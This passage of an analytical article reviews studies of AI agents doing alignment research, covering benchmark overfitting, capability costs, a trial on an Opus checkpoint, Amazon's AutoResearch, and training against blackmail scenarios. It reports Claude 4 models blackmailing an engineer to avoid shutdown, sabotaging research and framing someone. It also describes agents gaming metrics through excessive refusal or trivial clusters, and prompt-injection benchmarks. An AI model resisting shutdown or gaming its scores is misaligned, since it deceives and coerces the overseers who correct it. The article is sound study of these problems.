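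The agents' margin over people is hard to interpret. Twenty-eight safety researchers had up to eight hours per idea to propose methods for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers never saw a score or had a chance to revise their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods on a typical failure. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

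Starting from a researcher's written proposal didn't help either, as thirty runs that began with one did about as well as thirty that began without. In April, short hints had raised the agents' scores by keeping them from all trying the same few approaches. The August agents converged anyway, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. All the August agents could read a survey of earlier research that other agents had prepared, which may have made a human's suggestion less useful.

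### Searching on one benchmark

The August study differed from the April one in many ways, so its success can't be credited to any single change. But Chen and colleagues tested one change separately by letting agents search on a single benchmark.

They first did this for prompt injection. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark the agents had used. It closed only 2.0% on a second benchmark from the same suite, and on a third it made the model worse by 11.9%. Under the main experiment's scoring rule, that drop would have given the method a score of zero.

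The authors conclude that the method had learned only surface features of one benchmark. However, a chart in the first version of their paper shows that the same method closed 69.4% of the gap on a third unseen benchmark, InjecAgent, a result that the accompanying text omits. InjecAgent places the injected instruction in the output of one of the model's tools, so it is not a trivial variation on the original test. It was also the hidden benchmark for prompt injection in the main experiment. If a team had searched on one benchmark and checked the winning method only on InjecAgent, it would have concluded that the method generalized well.

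A larger experiment on jailbreaks gave clearer results. Three teams of eight agents searched for methods, each team on a different benchmark. Together they proposed 1,188 methods and trained 453.

| Benchmark the team searched on | Gap closed there by the median agent's best method |
|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 79.2% |
| HarmBench | 69.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 24.2% |

Chen and colleagues then tested each team's winner on three benchmarks that its agents had not used. On average, the scores changed by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. For each winner, one score rose and two fell.

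Agents searching on a single benchmark could also score well by making the model refuse more. On HarmBench, the methods the team rejected for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the methods it accepted. One of the rejected models answered only 6% of harmless requests.

The April search looked more like these single-benchmark runs than like the main August experiment, because its agents had one testbed and one type of task. This makes it more plausible that EM Posterior suited HelpSteer's chat comparisons but not Anthropic's own. However, the single-benchmark experiments changed the test but not the model, so they do not show whether searching on several benchmarks produces methods that work on more models. A search on one testbed can still produce a method that generalizes, since the best April method did almost as well on math as on chat.

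Chen and colleagues also tested whether methods that scored higher in the search led to better behavior in a Petri audit. For two failures, they audited methods from the bottom, middle and top of the ranking. On prompt injection, the untrained model had a Petri score of 8.7, where lower is safer. A mid-ranked method reduced the score to 2.5, and the top-ranked method reduced it to 2.1. On deception, the top-ranked method scored 5.7 and a mid-ranked method scored 5.4, a difference well within the noise.

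So most of the benefit came from finding a decent method, and little came from the long search for the best one. Because there were only four methods per failure, the paper leaves this as a question for further work. If the pattern is common, the difference between a PGR of 0.78 and one of 0.97 on a small testbed may be of very little use in predicting which method would do better in production.

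### Capability costs and a more cautious title

Chen and colleagues first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. A later version is titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which drops "Reliably" and limits the claim to failures that researchers already know how to measure.

The later version reports the same main results but weakens some of the claims. The first abstract describes the methods as "preserving general capability", and the later one as "largely preserving" it. The later abstract also specifies that the human researchers contributed "one-shot methods". In the first version, the authors argued that the work was fairly safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decided whether a fix worked. The later version refers only to benchmarks and evaluations chosen in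 advance, which people can still choose badly.

The correction to "largely" is fair, because models trained with the best methods scored lower on following instructions for all ten failures, and for five of them the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. On grade-school math, the model trained against reward hacking lost 10 points. These methods still passed the capability check because the tests of math and of following instructions had only 200 questions each, too few to reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. The paper acknowledges that the check can rule out a collapse but cannot show that a model is as capable as before.

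Like the half-point gain on Sonnet 4, a drop that is not significant by itself may still be real, and ten drops out of ten are hard to explain by chance. If the methods had no effect on following instructions, and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall about once in a thousand experiments. The true chance is higher because the ten tests used the same questions and some of the same models. Still, Anthropic overstated the result when it announced that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities".

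### The trial on Claude Opus 4.8

For the trial on a production-grade model, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 do the research and train an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a copy saved partway through the model's training. The checkpoint had received some supervised training on alignment, but not most of what Anthropic gives a model before release. Sonnet 5 scored slightly lower than the checkpoint on Epoch AI's index of general capability, 156 against 158. The team wanted to simulate a future in which today's best model helps align a stronger successor.

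Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. It could write or select training data but could not change the training method, which kept each attempt fast and cheap. A Petri audit scored every attempt on ten kinds of bad behavior. The team rejected any solution that made any of these behaviors significantly worse, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it more likely to notice that it was being tested.

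The best solution closed 65% of the gap between the checkpoint and a perfect audit score. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. By this measure, the agent achieved about nine tenths of the released model's improvement with around 2,400 training examples, which it built from simple templates and public datasets.

The paper compares this figure with the published training data sizes of two open models. Tülu 3 used about 300,000 preference pairs and Llama 2-Chat over 1.4 million, or roughly 125 and 580 times as many examples. Anthropic's announcement describes the solution as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than the company's own alignment procedure. If that refers to the number of examples, the procedure uses about 36 million. The paper does not give the 15,000 figure, and the announcement does not explain how Anthropic calculated it.

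The scores of 65% and 72% are also less comparable than they look. In the Opus trial, Sonnet 5 received a Petri score after every attempt and kept whatever raised it, and the final result came from the same audit. Petri had been an independent test in the experiments on small models. Chen and colleagues report no result for the winning solution on a separate benchmark. The 65% is also the best of more than 50 noisy scores, so some of it is probably luck.

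It is unclear which failures the audit measured. Chen and colleagues write in the main text that it covered all ten, and refer readers to an appendix for the setup. The appendix lists a different set of ten, including self-harm, sexual content and emotional reliance. Only deception, sycophancy and concealing uncertainty appear on both lists. If the trial used the appendix's list, it did not directly measure power seeking, reward hacking or prompt injection, which matter a good deal in a model that works as an agent.

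The same appendix describes two longer searches on large open models, which show how much the extra checks matter. Twelve agents worked for a week on GLM-4-32B, and another twelve on Qwen2.5-72B. The best acceptable solutions scored 21.6% on GLM and 38.7% on Qwen. Another GLM solution reached 48.0% and beat the accepted winner on nine of the ten behaviors, but the team rejected it because it made the model refuse harmless requests. Excessive refusal was a reason for 69 of the 73 rejections in the GLM run. An agent optimizing only for Petri scores would apparently have produced a model that looked safer but was much less useful.

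### Why the trial does not overturn the April result

The Opus trial shows that a Claude agent can improve a production-grade model on a measure the agent is allowed to optimize. This is evidence against the most pessimistic interpretation of the Sonnet 4 test, that agents' work is useful only on small open models. The trial does little to explain why EM Posterior failed.

Unlike the other experiment, the Opus trial did not involve weak-to-strong supervision. Sonnet 5 was slightly weaker than the checkpoint, but it acted as the researcher and did not label data for the checkpoint to imitate. It also learned from the Petri audit how well each attempt had worked. A method could therefore succeed in this trial without solving any of the problems that EM Posterior was designed to solve.

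Sonnet 5 also searched on the Opus checkpoint itself, so its methods did not have to transfer from a small model. It would have discarded any idea that did not work on Opus. Chen and colleagues had ten sets of methods from their own small models, and trying some of those on the Opus checkpoint would have come much closer to repeating the April test, but they report no such trial. The search on Opus is the closest published work to the missing control, a fresh search on the production model, but it would have to use the April task to serve as that control.

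The comparison is even less direct because the agents could change only the training data, and EM Posterior is a change to the training method. This restriction can also limit how much agents improve a model. When the team let agents reduce sycophancy in a small Qwen model using ordinary supervised training and any data they could construct, they closed only 4.5% of the gap. Allowing one addition to the training method, a term that keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself, raised this to 18.7%, and removing the restrictions raised it to 26.4%. Sonnet 5 did far better with data alone. The Opus checkpoint may have been easier to improve, perhaps because a more capable model learns more from a few good examples. But the model, the failures and the measure all changed, so the cause can't be determined.

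Chen and colleagues acknowledge most of their study's limits. They warn that benchmarks and audits are only proxies for how a model behaves in use, and that they measured a narrow set of capabilities. They also did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This matters most for the Opus trial, because an early checkpoint presumably still has a lot of training ahead of it. A fix that later training undoes would be of little use to Anthropic, even if the model had scored well on the audit.

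### A production-scale search at Amazon

Researchers at Amazon have also skipped the small-model stage. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks of experiments that agents ran on the company's book recommendations. The researchers extended AutoResearch, Andrej Karpathy's program in which a language model repeatedly edits a training script and keeps the changes that raise a score.

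One of their two systems represents each book as a list of 128 numbers, so that books bought by the same people are close together. The agents tried to raise its recall, which measures how often a customer's next purchase is among the six books closest to the one they bought last. Engineers had reached 3.79% after four weeks of work. The agents reached 6.90% in a little over 60 experiments, which took 9 to 19 hours each.

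That figure comes from the best of eleven evaluation dates. Averaged over all eleven, recall was 6.18%, still a large gain of 1.63 times. The team measured recall on past purchases, and its trial with live customers was still running when the paper came out. The agents worked at full scale from the start, so their results didn't have to carry over from a smaller scale. But each experiment cost hundreds of dollars, so they could try far fewer ideas than the April agents.

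The other system sorts books into a hierarchy of clusters, and its main score measured how similar the books in each cluster were. The agent found that it could raise this score just by creating more clusters. Many clusters at the deeper levels then contained a single book, which made them perfectly uniform but useless for browsing. The team limited the number of levels and added a measure of whether the clusters were usable. Even so, none of the 15 runs met all three of the team's criteria. Chandran and colleagues call this problem metric fixation and consider it unsolved.

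They argue that the recall system could not have had the same problem because it had only one measure, but it seems more accurate to say that nobody could have seen the problem there. The team caught it in the clusters because people looked at them and had other criteria to compare with the score. People have no such check when a search uses only one number, whether that is recall, PGR or an audit score.

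This second system also had a successful transfer. The team retested the agent's early design choices on a larger dataset before adopting them, and the best similarity score stayed almost the same, at 0.692 against 0.691. The result shows that findings from smaller experiments can hold at a larger scale, although adding data within one application is a much smaller step than moving from Qwen to Sonnet 4.

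### Training on cases like the test

The gap between a test score and general behavior also appears when people do the research, and Anthropic has measured it on Sonnet 4. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to fix misbehavior that the company had found in the Claude 4 models. In fictional scenarios, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. On average, Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs.

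The team first trained the model on cases like the test. The team generated thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and kept the responses in which the AI behaved well. This lowered the rate only to 15%. When the responses also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and more data lowered it to about 1%.

Training of this kind almost solved the problem as measured by the score, but it did not reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider it risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

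A different dataset lowered misbehavior on the test as much as the scenario data had, with 3 million tokens instead of about 85 million. In its conversations, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the AI gives a thoughtful answer. These conversations are quite unlike the test, because the AI has no goal of its own to protect and no chance to do anything drastic. The model trained on them also did best on a separate audit of general misbehavior.

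The team also tested whether gains from alignment training last through later reinforcement learning, a check missing from the Opus 4.8 trial. It trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about AIs acting well. The improvement lasted, but this does not show that Sonnet 5's 2,400 examples would have had the same effect.

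The advice data and the scenarios lowered the blackmail rate to about the same level, so an agent that saw only the blackmail test would have had no reason to prefer the advice data except its smaller size. Their results differed only on an audit that was not used in the training. The August experiments on small models included a check of this kind, but the trial on Opus 4.8 lacked one, though it would have mattered most there.
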